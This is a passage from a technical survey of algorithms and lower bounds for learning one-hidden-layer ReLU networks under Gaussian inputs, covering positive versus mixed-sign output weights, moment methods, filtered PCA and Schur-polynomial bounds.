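where u and v are unit vectors at a small angle θ. The singular values of W are √(1 + cos θ) and √(1 − cos θ), so κ = cot(θ/2). For θ = 0.01, κ is about 200. Smoothing can easily produce such a pair. If u and v start out identical, noise of length 0.007 in each leaves them at an angle of about 0.01.

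The two units are both on or both off unless x falls in the thin wedge where u·x and v·x have opposite signs. Outside the wedge, the label is (u + v)·x or 0, so it depends only on the sum u + v. A Gaussian input lands in the wedge with probability θ/π, about once in 314 examples. Even with exact labels, a learner therefore needs about πκ/2 examples on average to get one that could separate u from v. This agrees with a lower bound by Bakshi and colleagues, who show that the number of examples and the running time for recovery must grow at least linearly with κ.

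Moment-based methods need far more examples. The smaller nonzero eigenvalue of T_2 is c_2(1 − cos θ), about 0.000014. Averaging over N examples gives an error of roughly 1/√N, which falls below this eigenvalue only when N exceeds about 5 billion.

A learner that only has to predict can ignore the difference between u and v. If it replaces v with u, the output changes by θ/√2 in root mean square, or about 0.007, while the output itself has a root mean square of 1.4. The single unit ReLU((u + v)·x) does better still, because it is exactly right outside the wedge. Its mean squared error is

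(θ − sin θ)/π,

which corresponds to a root mean square of 0.0002.

Recovering the parameters therefore requires a bound on κ, but it is not obvious that prediction does. Awasthi and colleagues need a bound even for prediction because their algorithm finds the weights first. Later algorithms for positive output weights predict well without any bound on κ. The signs of the output weights matter. If they are 1/θ and −1/θ, the output (ReLU(u·x) − ReLU(v·x))/θ has a root mean square of about 0.7 however small θ is, but a learner that treated u and v as the same vector would predict zero everywhere.

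## Positive output weights and the cost of cancellation, 2020–2024

Two papers from June 2020 showed how much the signs of the output weights affect learning when the inputs are Gaussian. If the weights are all positive, a learner can find every relevant direction from the second moment alone, whatever the condition number κ. All of a network's low-degree moments can cancel when the signs are mixed, and polynomial-time methods that rely on correlations with the label, including gradient descent on the squared error, then fail.

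### What the second moment shows

Let every hidden weight vector have length 1 and leave out biases. Up to a constant factor, the degree-2 Hermite moment tensor is the matrix

A = E[f(x)(xxᵀ − I)] = (1/√(2π)) Σ_i a_i w_i w_iᵀ.

For a unit vector v, vᵀAv is therefore proportional to Σ_i a_i (w_i·v)². If all the output weights are positive, no term is negative, and the sum is zero only when v is perpendicular to every w_i. The output does not change along such a direction, so prediction does not depend on the directions where vᵀAv is zero.

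Negative output weights allow the terms to cancel. Compare the two functions

f_+(x) = |x_1| + |x_2| + (|x_1 + x_2| + |x_1 − x_2|)/√2,

f_−(x) = |x_1| + |x_2| − (|x_1 + x_2| + |x_1 − x_2|)/√2.

Since |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t), f_+ and f_− are each a network of eight ReLUs, with unit weight vectors at multiples of 45° in the plane of the first two coordinates. All the output weights are 1, except that the four diagonal units in f_− have output weight −1.

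The moment of degree m in a direction v is c_m Σ_i a_i (w_i·v)^m. It is zero for odd m because the terms for w_i and −w_i cancel. The table gives the sum for even m when v lies in the plane, at angle φ to the first axis.

| Degree | Four axis units | Four diagonal units | f_+ | f_− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 3/2 + ½ cos 4φ | 3/2 − ½ cos 4φ | 3 | cos 4φ |
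| 6 | 5/4 + ¾ cos 4φ | 5/4 − ¾ cos 4φ | 5/2 | (3/2) cos 4φ |

For f_+, the matrix A has two eigenvalues of about 1.6, whose eigenvectors span the plane, and its other eigenvalues are all zero. For f_−, A is the zero matrix, as it would be if every label were zero. Yet f_− is far from zero. At distance r from the origin within the plane, it ranges from −0.41r on the axes to 0.41r on the diagonals, and its root mean square is 0.34.

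A learner could still find the plane of f_− from the degree-4 tensor, which has d⁴ entries. In networks with more units, the first nonzero moment can have a higher degree.

### An algorithm that ignores the condition number

In 2017 Adam Klivans posed the problem of learning sums of ReLUs with positive output weights under Gaussian inputs. Nobody had a polynomial-time algorithm, even for three units and exact labels, unless the weight vectors were well-conditioned. In *Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for PAC Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks*, Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues (2020) solved the problem for small widths.

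1. Estimate A by averaging y(xxᵀ − I) over the examples. If the labels are of constant size, about dk/η² examples, up to logarithmic factors, bring the error in every direction below η.
2. Find the k eigenvectors of the estimate with the largest eigenvalues. Let V be the space they span.
3. Cover a ball in V with a grid, or net, of points spaced about ε/k apart. The average label is an estimate of Σ_i a_i/√(2π), and this shows how large the ball must be.
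4. For every choice of k grid points u_1, …, u_k, measure the squared error of Σ_i ReLU(u_i·x) on fresh examples. Output the best of these networks.

The length of u_i is the output weight of unit i, so the learner returns a network of width k with positive weights and is therefore proper.

The last step is a brute-force search. A unit ball in k dimensions needs at most (1 + 2k/ε)^k grid points, and the learner tries every set of k points. For k = 3 and ε = 0.1 this bound allows about 10^16 candidate networks, and for k = 10 about 10^230. The number of candidates does not depend on d, however, so the total time is

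poly(d/ε) + (k/ε)^{O(k²)}.

This is polynomial in d as long as k grows no faster than about √(log d). When d is one million, √(ln d) is only about 3.7.

No condition number appears, and the reason is a short calculation. Let r be the part of w_i that lies outside V. The true matrix A has rank at most k, so outside V the estimate has no eigenvalue above η, and hence rᵀAr ≤ 2η‖r‖². On the other hand w_i·r = ‖r‖², and the terms of the other units can only increase rᵀAr. Therefore

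a_i ‖r‖⁴/√(2π) ≤ rᵀAr ≤ 2η‖r‖²,

which gives a_i‖r‖² ≤ 5.02η. Either w_i lies close to V, or its output weight is small. In both cases the learner can safely replace w_i by its projection onto V, since this changes the unit's contribution by at most a_i²‖r‖² in mean square.

In the earlier example, the two units u and v are at an angle of 0.01. If η is 0.001, the noise is much larger than the smaller nonzero eigenvalue of A, and the second eigenvector points in an arbitrary direction. But the first eigenvector lies close to u + v, and both u and v are within 0.005 of the line through u + v, which is close enough because the algorithm doesn't need to distinguish u from v.

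The calculation fails when the other units can have negative terms. For f_−, the noise in the estimate alone determines V, so the search in step 4 has no good candidate to find. Step 3 also fails, because the average of f_− is zero and gives no bound on its weights.

Diakonikolas and colleagues' guarantee also holds when the labels have random noise of variance σ², with a squared error of at most ε²(E[f²] + σ²). It extends to other non-negative activations of bounded slope if their degree-2 coefficient is positive.

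### Hiding a plane

For mixed signs, Diakonikolas and colleagues generalized f_− to

F(x) = Σ_{j=1}^{2k} (−1)^j ReLU(x_1 cos(πj/k) + x_2 sin(πj/k)),

a network with 2k units at equal angles and alternating signs. The case k = 4 is f_−. As a function of the angle φ, the power (w_j·v)^m is a combination of waves cos(lφ) and sin(lφ) with l ≤ m. The alternating sum over 2k equally spaced directions cancels every wave with l < k, so all moments below degree k vanish. The number k must be even. For odd k above 1, opposite units have opposite signs, each pair reduces to a linear function, and these linear functions add up to zero.

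The output weights need not be extreme. The root mean square of F is about 1.3/k, so output weights of about 0.8k in absolute value bring it to 1. But the hidden weight vectors all lie in one plane, so κ is infinite when there are more than two of them. The tensor methods of the previous section therefore do not apply to these networks.

We can place F in a random plane of the d-dimensional space instead of the plane of the first two coordinates. The overlap of two planes is the largest inner product between a unit vector in one and a unit vector in the other. For random planes it is of order 1/√d. Because the Hermite expansion of F starts at degree k, the correlation between copies of F in two planes, scaled to mean square 1, is at most the k-th power of the overlap. In 10,000 dimensions a typical overlap is about 0.02, so the correlation is at most about 1.6 × 10^(−7) for k = 4 and 10^(−17)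 for k = 10. For any constant c below 1/2, there are at least 2^{Ω(d^c)} planes whose pairwise overlaps are all O(d^{c−1/2}).

Such a family is hard for correlational statistical query (CSQ) algorithms. A CSQ learner chooses a function q with values between −1 and 1 and receives the average E[f(x)q(x)] to within a tolerance τ. Suppose the answer is always zero. This answer is false only for copies whose correlation with q exceeds τ in absolute value, and there cannot be many of them. If s copies, with pairwise correlations of at most γ, all have a correlation above τ with q, then their sum has a correlation above sτ with q. But the root mean square of the sum is at most √(s + s²γ). Hence sτ ≤ √(s + s²γ), and if τ² > γ,

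s ≤ 1/(τ² − γ).

Including negative correlations doubles this number, so each query eliminates at most 2/(τ² − γ) of the exponentially many planes. Until the learner has eliminated almost all of them, no single prediction can be close to every remaining copy.

Since γ is d^{−Ω(k)}, a CSQ learner needs either queries of accuracy d^{−Ω(k)} or 2^{d^{Ω(1)}} queries, even to reach a small constant error. Estimating an average to within τ takes about 1/τ² examples, so the first option requires d^{Ω(k)} examples. Unlike the cryptographic bounds, this one needs no unproved assumption, but it applies only to CSQ algorithms. The learner for positive weights is a CSQ algorithm, since it builds its matrix and compares candidates using only correlations with the label. Within the CSQ model, networks with positive output weights are therefore provably easier to learn than networks with mixed signs when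 the width grows slowly with d.

### Gradient descent as a list of queries

In the same week, Goel, Gollakota and colleagues (2020), in *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent*, proved a similar bound with a different family. Choose a set S of s input coordinates and write x_S for those coordinates of x. The network has one unit for each of the 2^s vectors w of signs:

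f_S(x) = Σ_w (w_1⋯w_s) ReLU(w·x_S/√s).

When S = {1, 2}, f_S is (|x_1 + x_2| − |x_1 − x_2|)/√2. Flipping the sign of any coordinate in S flips the sign of f_S, because it swaps units with opposite output weights. If S and T are different sets of the same size, some coordinate lies in S but not in T. Flipping that coordinate changes the sign of the product f_S f_T, so the product averages to zero over Gaussian inputs.

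There are about d^s such sets, so a CSQ learner needs either d^{Ω(s)} queries or query accuracy finer than d^{−Ω(s)}. The exponent scales with the logarithm of the width, whereas in the construction of Diakonikolas and colleagues it scales with the width itself. With 64 units, all moments below degree 6 are zero in the sign-vector network, and all moments below degree 32 are zero in the alternating network.

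Goel and colleagues also explain why the bounds apply to training. If the learner's network computes h(x), the gradient of its mean squared error is

2E[h(x)∇h(x)] − 2E[y∇h(x)].

The first average involves no labels, so a learner that knows the input distribution can compute it on its own. The second is a list of correlations between the label and known functions of x, one for each trainable weight, so gradient descent is a CSQ algorithm for any network it trains. Widening the network, as in the tangent-kernel results, or adding random noise to the gradient does not change this.

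### Escaping the bound by squaring the labels

A learner with real-valued labels can ask about more than correlations. It can square each label before averaging, for example. When F has mean square 1, the matrix

E[F(x)²(xxᵀ − I)]

is exactly the projection onto the hidden plane, for every even k. For unscaled f_− it is about 0.12 times this projection. The positive and negative parts of F no longer cancel because F² is never negative. So the second moment of the squared labels reveals the plane with a number of examples polynomial in d, and the learner can then search for the angle within the plane. The family that defeats every efficient CSQ algorithm is easy for a statistical query (SQ) algorithm that may average any function of the input and the label.

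This is a general weakness of arguments based on uncorrelated functions. Goel and colleagues point out that Hermite polynomials of degree m in d variables form a family of d^{O(m)} exactly uncorrelated functions. No efficient CSQ algorithm can learn this family, but an SQ algorithm can learn it in time polynomial in d and log m.

The loophole disappears when the labels are +1 or −1. The square of such a label is always 1, and any function of x and y is the sum of a part that does not depend on y and a part that is y times a function of x. Every statistical query is then in effect a correlational one. Goel and colleagues studied random labels of this type whose average at x is the output of a one-hidden-layer network passed through an S-shaped function such as tanh. They proved that every SQ algorithm needs superpolynomial resources to do slightly better than guessing. The bound becomes exponential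 in the width if the alternating network replaces theirs.

Stochastic gradient descent falls outside the model for another reason, because it processes examples one at a time rather than using only averages over the distribution. Goel and colleagues cite a proof that SGD on a suitably designed network can imitate any polynomial-time learner, so an unconditional lower bound for SGD would prove P ≠ NP.

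### Polynomials that vanish on the weight vectors

The positive-weight algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues is exponential in k² because it searches a k-dimensional space. Low-degree moments can narrow this search even when they don't determine the weight vectors. For example, rotating the eight vectors of f_+ within their plane leaves every moment below degree 8 unchanged, but these moments determine the plane, and searching a plane takes little computation. Diakonikolas and Kane (2020) showed in *Small Covers for Near-Zero Sets of Polynomials and Learning Latent Variable Models* that whenever the weights are positive, moments of moderate degree narrow the possibilities for the k vectors to a set of much lower dimension than k.

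First reduce the problem to k dimensions with the matrix A, as before. Then consider polynomials p in which every term has degree m. The square of p has degree 2m, so the learner can compute

Q(p) = Σ_i a_i p(w_i)²

from the Hermite moment tensor of degree 2m. With positive weights, Q(p) is zero exactly when p is zero at every w_i. The polynomials of degree m in k variables form a space of dimension C(k + m − 1, m), the number of ways to choose m variables with repetition. Vanishing at k given points imposes only k linear conditions, so for m ≥ 2 most of this space vanishes on all the weight vectors, and the learner can find it by computing the eigenvectors of Q.

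Orthonormal weight vectors show how much this helps. If the w_i are the coordinate vectors e_1, …, e_k, all the products x_i x_j with i ≠ j vanish on them. A point where all these products vanish has at most one nonzero coordinate, so it lies on one of the k axes. For k = 10 and ε = 0.1, about 100 points are enough to come within ε of every point of the axes inside the unit ball, while the standard bound for the whole ball is 2 × 10^13 points.

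In general, if the set where all these polynomials vanish has dimension D, then C(D + m − 1, m) ≤ k. For k = 1,000 this allows D to be 1,000 when m = 1, but at most 44 when m = 2 and 17 when m = 3. Low dimension does not by itself guarantee a small cover, because a curve can wind through the whole ball. Estimated moments also give only polynomials that nearly vanish. The main theorem of Diakonikolas and Kane handles both problems, giving a set of at most

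(2mk/ε)^{O(m² k^{1/m})}

points that comes within ε of every unit vector where the polynomials nearly vanish. Their proof fixes the first few coordinates of a point and substitutes them into the polynomials. Usually this leaves many independent polynomials in the remaining coordinates, and so few ways to complete the point. The exceptional choices lie near a low-dimensional subspace, and the same argument applies again there.

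The learner then has a list of candidate vectors that includes a good approximation to every w_i with a non-negligible output weight. Instead of trying all sets of k candidates, it makes a ReLU from every candidate and fits non-negative output weights to all of them at once. This is a convex problem, because the hidden weight vectors are now fixed. Even with m = 1, this change reduces the exponent from order k² to order k. With m = log k, the factor k^{1/m} is constant, and the time becomes

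poly(dk/ε) + (k/ε)^{O(log² k)}.

The number of examples is of order d²k²/ε⁶ plus (k/ε)^{O(log k)}. If m is fixed instead, the number of examples is polynomial, but the running time is exponential in k^{1/m}, up to logarithmic factors.

This improves greatly on (k/ε)^{O(k²)}, but it is still quasi-polynomial in k, even at constant accuracy. The learner is also improper, and its output can contain quasi-polynomially many ReLUs. The method depends little on the activation, as long as the activation's even-degree Hermite coefficients are nonzero. It also learns mixtures of spherical Gaussians, with the centres and mixing proportions in place of the w_i and a_i.

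### Tensors too large to write down

A learner that only has to predict can estimate the function's Hermite expansion up to some degree n and drop the rest, without listing candidate vectors. But the tensors in this expansion can be too large to store. With d = 100, the tensor of degree 20 has 10^40 entries. *Implicit High-Order Moment Tensor Estimation and Learning Latent Variable Models* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2024) shows how to compute with such tensors without writing them down, by generalizing a technique that Li and Liu introduced in 2022 for clustering Gaussian mixtures.

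Rearrange the entries of the degree-2t tensor Σ_i a_i w_i^⊗2t into a matrix with d^t rows and d^t columns. This matrix is

Σ_i a_i w_i^⊗t (w_i^⊗t)ᵀ,

so its rank is at most k. With positive weights, its columns span a space W_t that contains every w_i^⊗t. For t = 1 this is the span of the weight vectors, which the learner finds from the top k eigenvectors of A. Each later space is a small extension of the previous one. Since w_i^⊗(t+1) is the product of w_i^⊗t, which lies in W_t, and one more copy of w_i, the learner only has to look for W_{t+1} among products of W_t with the d-dimensional input space. These products have dimension kd, not d^{t+1}. At each step, the learner estimates a matrix with kd rows and kd columns, takes its top k singular vectors, and keeps them as a map from kd numbers to k numbers. With d = 100 and k = 10, each map is an array of 10,000 numbers.

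It remains to apply these maps to the examples, whose Hermite tensors are also too large. Diakonikolas and Kane replace the Hermite tensor of x by a random one with the same average. If z is an independent Gaussian vector and i the square root of −1, the normalized Hermite tensor of degree t is

E_z[Re((x + iz)^⊗t)]/√(t!).

For instance, in one dimension with t = 2, the real part of (x + iz)² is x² − z², and its average over z is the Hermite polynomial x² − 1. The tensor inside the average is a power of the single vector x + iz. A learner can therefore multiply in one factor at a time and apply the next map after each multiplication, so it never handles more than kd complex numbers at once.

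The error bound for the spaces W_t grows only in proportion to the number of steps, because the weight vectors have length 1 and so each step adds a fixed amount to the bound instead of multiplying it. Positive output weights are essential here for the same reason as in the 2020 algorithm. If one w_i^⊗t had a large part outside the estimated space, the other units could not cancel its contribution to the matrix. The first step would fail for f_−, whose degree-2 matrix is zero even though its degree-4 tensor is not.

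To predict the label of a new input, the learner projects both the estimated moment tensor and the input's Hermite tensor down to k numbers, takes the inner product, and adds up the results for all degrees up to n. The whole method takes time poly(dk/ε) · 2^{O(n)}, because the random fluctuations in the estimates can grow exponentially with the degree. For ReLUs the kink makes the Hermite coefficients shrink slowly, so n must be polynomial in 1/ε, and the time is

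poly(d, k) · 2^{poly(1/ε)}.

For cosine activations of bounded frequency, whose coefficients shrink much faster, the same algorithm runs in time polynomial in d, k and 1/ε.

This was the first algorithm for positive sums of ReLUs to run in time polynomial in both d and k at any constant accuracy ε, with no condition on the weight vectors. The running time stays polynomial if ε shrinks slowly, like 1/log^c(dk) for some constant c > 0. If ε is as small as one over a polynomial in d and k, the quasi-polynomial algorithm from 2020 is faster. For output weights of mixed sign, Diakonikolas and Kane cite cryptographic results that rule out any running time polynomial in d and k.

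Neither improvement produces a convenient predictor. The 2024 learner outputs a compressed polynomial of degree n and does not identify the units. The time bounds for evaluating even one new input are superpolynomial in k for the 2020 output and in 1/ε for the 2024 output. Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time*. Their paper, from October 2026, proves that under Gaussian inputs an algorithm can learn positive sums of ReLUs in time polynomial in d, k and 1/ε together.

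## Narrow networks with arbitrary signs, 2020–2025

The 2020 algorithm for positive output weights first finds the subspace that the hidden weight vectors span, then searches inside it for a function that fits the labels. The same approach can work for mixed signs if the width k is small, since the search's running time depends on k but not on the input dimension d.

With mixed signs, the degree-2 moment matrix can be zero, so the learner needs another way to find the subspace. The algorithms in this section find the subspace without any assumption on signs or condition numbers, but their running times are exponential in k, 1/ε, or both.

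Running times of 2^k·d² and d^k are both polynomial in d for each fixed k, but the second grows much faster with k when d is large. If d is 1,000 and k rises from 5 to 10, the first goes from about 3 × 10^7 to about 10^9, and the second from 10^15 to 10^30. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some algorithm solves it in time g(k)·d^c, where g can be any function and c does not depend on k.

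### Why the error has to be absolute

When all output weights are positive, a network with a small output must have small output weights. With mixed signs, large units can cancel almost everywhere. Diakonikolas and Kane (2023), in *Efficiently Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks via Schur Polynomials*, give the example

f(x) = ReLU(u·x) + ReLU(v·x) − ReLU((u + v)·x),

where u and v are unit vectors at a small angle θ. The three terms add up to zero unless x falls in the thin wedge where u·x and v·x have opposite signs, which a Gaussian input does with probability θ/π. Inside the wedge, f equals the smaller of |u·x| and |v·x|.

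Suppose a learner must get its error below a tenth of the root mean square of f. The zero function's error is too large, so the learner needs at least one example with a nonzero label. If θ is 10^(−6), only about one example in three million has a nonzero label. Since θ can be as small as we like, no number of examples that depends only on d, k and ε is enough, even with unlimited computing time.

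Theorems for mixed signs therefore measure absolute error and limit the scale of the network. Some bound Σ_i |a_i|, and others bound the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest ratio of a change in the output to the change in the input. Either bound excludes the example, because scaling f to a root mean square of 1 multiplies both quantities by about 4.3/θ^1.5.

### Filtered PCA

Chen, Klivans and Meka (2020), in *Learning Deep ReLU Networks Is Fixed-Parameter Tractable*, gave the first algorithm of this kind for mixed signs. It covers bias-free ReLU networks with any number of hidden layers. All previously known algorithms for networks with two or more hidden layers took time exponential in d, even for networks of constant size.

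Write V for the subspace on which the output depends and r for its dimension, which is at most the width of the first hidden layer. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which data vary most, by computing the top eigenvectors of a covariance matrix. Applied to Gaussian inputs it finds nothing, because they vary equally in all directions. Filtered PCA first discards every example whose label is small, and then looks for directions in which the remaining inputs no longer look Gaussian. The learner estimates

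M_τ = E[1{|y| > τ}(xxᵀ − I)],

where 1{|y| > τ} is 1 if the label exceeds a threshold τ in absolute value and 0 otherwise. Along a direction perpendicular to V, the input is independent of the label, so filtering changes nothing and M_τ is zero there.

To see that M_τ is nonzero, let Λ be the Lipschitz constant of f. The network has no biases, so f(0) = 0 and |f(x)| ≤ Λ‖x_V‖, where x_V is the projection of x onto V. If τ = Λ√(2r), every example that passes the filter has ‖x_V‖² > 2r, while the average over all inputs is r. The r eigenvalues of M_τ within V therefore sum to at least r times the probability that an example passes, so at least one of them is as large as that probability.

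The eight-unit network f_− from the previous section, whose degree-2 moment matrix is zero, shows the effect. With τ = 0.5, about 14% of the examples pass, and M_τ is about 0.18 times the projection onto the hidden plane, so both directions appear at once. The threshold in the general argument is far more conservative, about 2.2 for f_−, and fewer than one example in 800,000 passes it. The algorithm's exponential complexity comes from this step, since a network with a small output reaches a high threshold only far from the origin, where Gaussian inputs are exponentially rare.

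Filtered PCA uses a filter that is a nonlinear function of the label, so it is not a correlational (CSQ) method and the lower bounds for CSQ algorithms do not apply to it. It takes time g(k) times a fixed power of d to learn the networks that Chen and colleagues cite as hard for gradient descent.

In general, a filter on |y| is guaranteed to find only one direction w. The label may be large because x is long in the direction w, and the examples that pass then carry little information about the rest of V. Once the learner has found a subspace W, it should instead filter on the residual |y − f(x_W)|. The residual is at most Λ times the length of the part of x in V but outside W, so the earlier argument applies again. Either the residual has mean square below ε and the search can stop, or the filter produces a new direction.

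Since f is unknown, the learner tries each network in a fine grid of ReLU networks on W as the filter. One of them is close to f(x_W). The hardest part of the proof shows that a small error in the filter causes only a small error in the matrix. The second error has to grow linearly with the first. If it grew like a square root, for example, the errors would compound over r rounds, and the first direction would need an accuracy doubly exponential in r.

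If S is the total number of hidden units and the product of the layers' spectral norms is constant, the algorithm needs

d · exp(O(r³/ε² + rS))

examples to reach mean squared error ε, and its running time is about d² times a larger exponential. It is a proper learner, since it returns a ReLU network. The dependence on d could hardly be better, but the other factor is astronomical. With r = 3 and ε = 0.1, the term r³/ε² alone is 2,700, and e^2700 is about 10^1172.

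### Separating units with high moments

Even for constant k, then, filtered PCA takes time exponential in 1/ε. Chen, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Narrow One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks*, gave the first algorithm for one hidden layer that is polynomial in both d and 1/ε whenever k is constant. They went back to Hermite moments, which are available without filtering. For even ℓ, a learner can estimate the tensor Σ_i a_i w_i^⊗ℓ. Multiplying it by a random unit vector g along all but two of its indices gives the matrix

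M_ℓ = Σ_i a_i (w_i·g)^(ℓ−2) w_i w_iᵀ.

The coefficients change with ℓ, so matrices of different degrees combine the same k rank-one matrices in different proportions. Some of these combinations may vanish through cancellation, but enough of them together reveal the weight vectors.

The difficulty is weight vectors that almost coincide. Replacing a cluster of nearby units with a single unit hardly changes the output, but this works only if there is a gap in the distances, with every other vector either very close to a given one or much farther away. The gap is needed because telling apart clusters at distance γ requires moments with error much smaller than γ, while merging vectors at distances up to γ already causes an error of about γ. In the worst case, the only gap that works for all vectors at once can be at extremely small scales.

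Chen and colleagues showed that a gap around some of the units is enough to learn the network. Their algorithm recovers those units, subtracts their contribution from the labels and repeats the process on the remainder, for about log k stages. Errors grow from stage to stage, so the first stage must be very accurate. The running time is (d/ε)^{h(k)}, with h(k) = k^{O(log² k)}.

The stages turned out to be unnecessary. In July 2023, Chen and Narayanan, in *A faster and simpler algorithm for learning shallow networks*, proved that the matrices from the first stage already contain all the necessary information. Write x_i = (w_i·g)² and suppose that a group I of these numbers is separated from the others by at least Δ. The polynomial

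p(x) = Π_{j∉I} (1 − Π_{i∈I} (x − x_i)/(x_j − x_i))

is 1 at every x_i in the group and 0 at all the others. Combining the matrices M_2, M_4, M_6, … with the coefficients of p gives Σ_{i∈I} a_i w_i w_iᵀ, to which only the units in the group contribute.

Take x_1 = 0.20, x_2 = 0.21 and x_3 = 0.80. The polynomial that selects the first two together is

p(x) = 1 − (x − 0.20)(x − 0.21)/0.354,

and its largest coefficient is about 2.8. Selecting x_1 alone would mean dividing by 0.006 instead, which gives coefficients above 160 and magnifies any error in the moments accordingly. The distances within a group do not appear in the denominators, so they can be arbitrarily small.

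The learner collects the main eigenvectors of all the matrices, without identifying the groups or computing p. The existence of p guarantees that the span of these eigenvectors comes close to every group, except possibly those whose output weights nearly cancel, and those groups contribute almost nothing to the output. Since p can have degree up to about k², the learner needs moments up to degree 2k² + 2. The total running time, including a search over networks in the subspace, is (dkR/ε)^{O(k²)}, where R bounds Σ_i |a_i|.

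### Why moments up to order k suffice

Diakonikolas and Kane's paper, dated one day later, reduces the exponent from k² to k with a short algorithm. They assume Σ_i |a_i| ≤ 1 and measure the error as a root mean square.

1. Estimate the Hermite moment tensors T_1, …, T_4k to within (ε/k)^{Ck}, where C is a large constant.
2. For a unit vector v, let Q(v) be the sum of the squared norms of T_1v, …, T_4kv, where T_mv is the tensor T_m multiplied by v along one index. Let V be the span of the top k eigenvectors of Q.
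3. Project the inputs onto V and estimate the Hermite expansion of the label there, up to degree about ε^(−4/3).
4. Return the resulting polynomial.

The degree in step 3 comes from the slow decay of the ReLU's Hermite coefficients. The square of the m-th coefficient shrinks like m^(−5/2), so the squares above degree D add up to about D^(−3/2), which is at most ε² when D is about ε^(−4/3). If the constant is 1, D is 22 for ε = 0.1. A polynomial of degree 22 has 2,300 coefficients in three variables, but about 10^24 in 100 variables.

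V need not contain the weight vectors. Step 2 guarantees only that moments up to degree 4k nearly vanish in the directions outside V, but the prediction uses moments up to degree D, which is higher. If the part of a weight vector outside V had little effect on the low moments but a large effect on the high ones, the prediction would fail. Diakonikolas and Kane proved that this cannot happen, because the low moments control all the others.

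Consider ordinary numbers instead of tensors. Let

M_t = a_1 x_1^t + … + a_k x_k^t, with every |x_i| ≤ 1.

For k = 2, both x_1 and x_2 are roots of z² = (x_1 + x_2)z − x_1x_2. Multiplying by z^(t−2) and adding up the two terms gives the recurrence

M_t = (x_1 + x_2)M_{t−1} − x_1x_2 M_{t−2}.

So M_0 and M_1 determine the whole sequence, and if both are zero, everything after them is zero too. But the learner knows only that they are small, and a recurrence can magnify small numbers. With a_1 = 1, a_2 = −1, x_1 = 0.9 and x_2 = 0.8, we have M_0 = 0, M_1 = 0.1 and

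M_2 = 1.7 · 0.1 − 0.72 · 0 = 0.17,

M_3 = 1.7 · 0.17 − 0.72 · 0.1 = 0.217.

If one bounds each step separately, replacing the minus sign by a plus, the bound roughly doubles every time. Applying the recurrence repeatedly and collecting terms gives a much better one. For instance,

M_4 = (x_1³ + x_1²x_2 + x_1x_2² + x_2³)M_1 − x_1x_2(x_1² + x_1x_2 + x_2²)M_0.

In general, M_1 has a coefficient made of t monomials and M_0 has one made of t − 1. Each monomial is at most 1 in absolute value, so

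|M_t| ≤ t|M_1| + (t − 1)|M_0|.

| t | M_t | Bound from collected terms | Bound from separate steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.170 | 0.2 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.217 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| 6 | 0.269 | 0.6 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 0.241 | 1.0 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.110 | 2.0 | 72,000 |

The factor t is sometimes necessary. If x_1 = 1 and x_2 = 1 − δ for a tiny δ, then M_1 = δ and M_t is close to tδ.

The two coefficients are also quotients,

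(x_1^t − x_2^t)/(x_1 − x_2) and (x_1^t x_2 − x_1 x_2^t)/(x_1 − x_2).

They come from solving for a_1 and a_2 in terms of M_0 and M_1 and substituting the result into M_t. The denominator is tiny when x_1 and x_2 nearly coincide, which is why recovering the individual units is hopeless in that case. In the formula for M_t, however, the denominator divides the numerator exactly, leaving a polynomial with non-negative coefficients. Such quotients are Schur polynomials. For k variables, the numerator and denominator are determinants of powers of the x_i, and the division is again exact.

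Since the coefficients are non-negative, a Schur polynomial is largest when every x_i is 1, where its value is just the sum of its coefficients. Estimating these sums gives, for t ≥ k,

|M_t| ≤ C(t, k − 1) (2k)^k · max(|M_0|, …, |M_{k−1}|),

where C(t, k − 1) is a binomial coefficient. For fixed k the bound grows only like t^(k−1), and it does not depend on how close together the x_i are.

The same identity holds for tensors, with products of vectors in place of products of numbers. Diakonikolas and Kane apply it to the error from the projection onto V,

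Σ_i a_i (w_i^⊗m − (Pw_i)^⊗m),

where Pw_i is the projection of w_i. This is a combination of tensor powers of 2k vectors. For ReLUs only the even moments carry information beyond degree 1, so the first 2k even degrees are needed, and this is why the algorithm stops at degree 4k. Up to degree D, the errors can grow by a factor of at most (k/ε)^{O(k)}, and the accuracy in step 1 is fine enough to absorb it.

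Estimating d^{4k} tensor entries to that accuracy requires (dk/ε)^{O(k)} examples, and the running time has the same form. For d = 100 and k = 3, the degree-12 tensor has 10^24 entries. The learner is improper, and evaluating its output on a single input can also take time (dk/ε)^{O(k)}.

### How close this is to optimal

The algorithm averages only products of the label with polynomials of the input, so it is a CSQ algorithm, and the lower bound of d^{Ω(k)} from 2020 applies to it. The alternating networks behind that bound, with n units in one plane, have no nonzero moments below degree n/2. A moment-based learner must therefore use moments of at least that degree, and Diakonikolas and Kane's uses moments up to degree 4n. The upper and lower bounds on the exponent of d thus differ only by a constant factor. Chen and Narayanan note that their own algorithm also takes time d^{O(k)} on the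 alternating networks, because the weight vectors are well separated and span only a plane.

The match does not apply to learners that transform the labels, and filtered PCA already avoids the factor d^k. No known algorithm combines filtered PCA's fixed power of d with a polynomial dependence on 1/ε and k. In October 2026, Diakonikolas and colleagues still cited (dk/ε)^{O(k)} as the latest improvement for general signs, and listed as an open problem whether networks without biases can be learned in fully polynomial time. However, they mentioned that if the learner can choose its inputs and ask for their labels, a 2021 algorithm by Chen, Klivans and Meka runs in time polynomial in d, k, 1/ε and the bounds on the weights, even with biases.

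### Small width does not help on arbitrary inputs

All these algorithms need Gaussian inputs, or at least a known distribution with similar properties. Goel, Klivans and colleagues (2020) proved in *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks* that, on arbitrary inputs, fitting k ReLUs to exact labels is NP-hard for every constant k ≥ 2. The problem remains NP-hard when the labels come from a plain sum of k ReLUs and the learner may also use negative output weights, so positive weights do not help here either.

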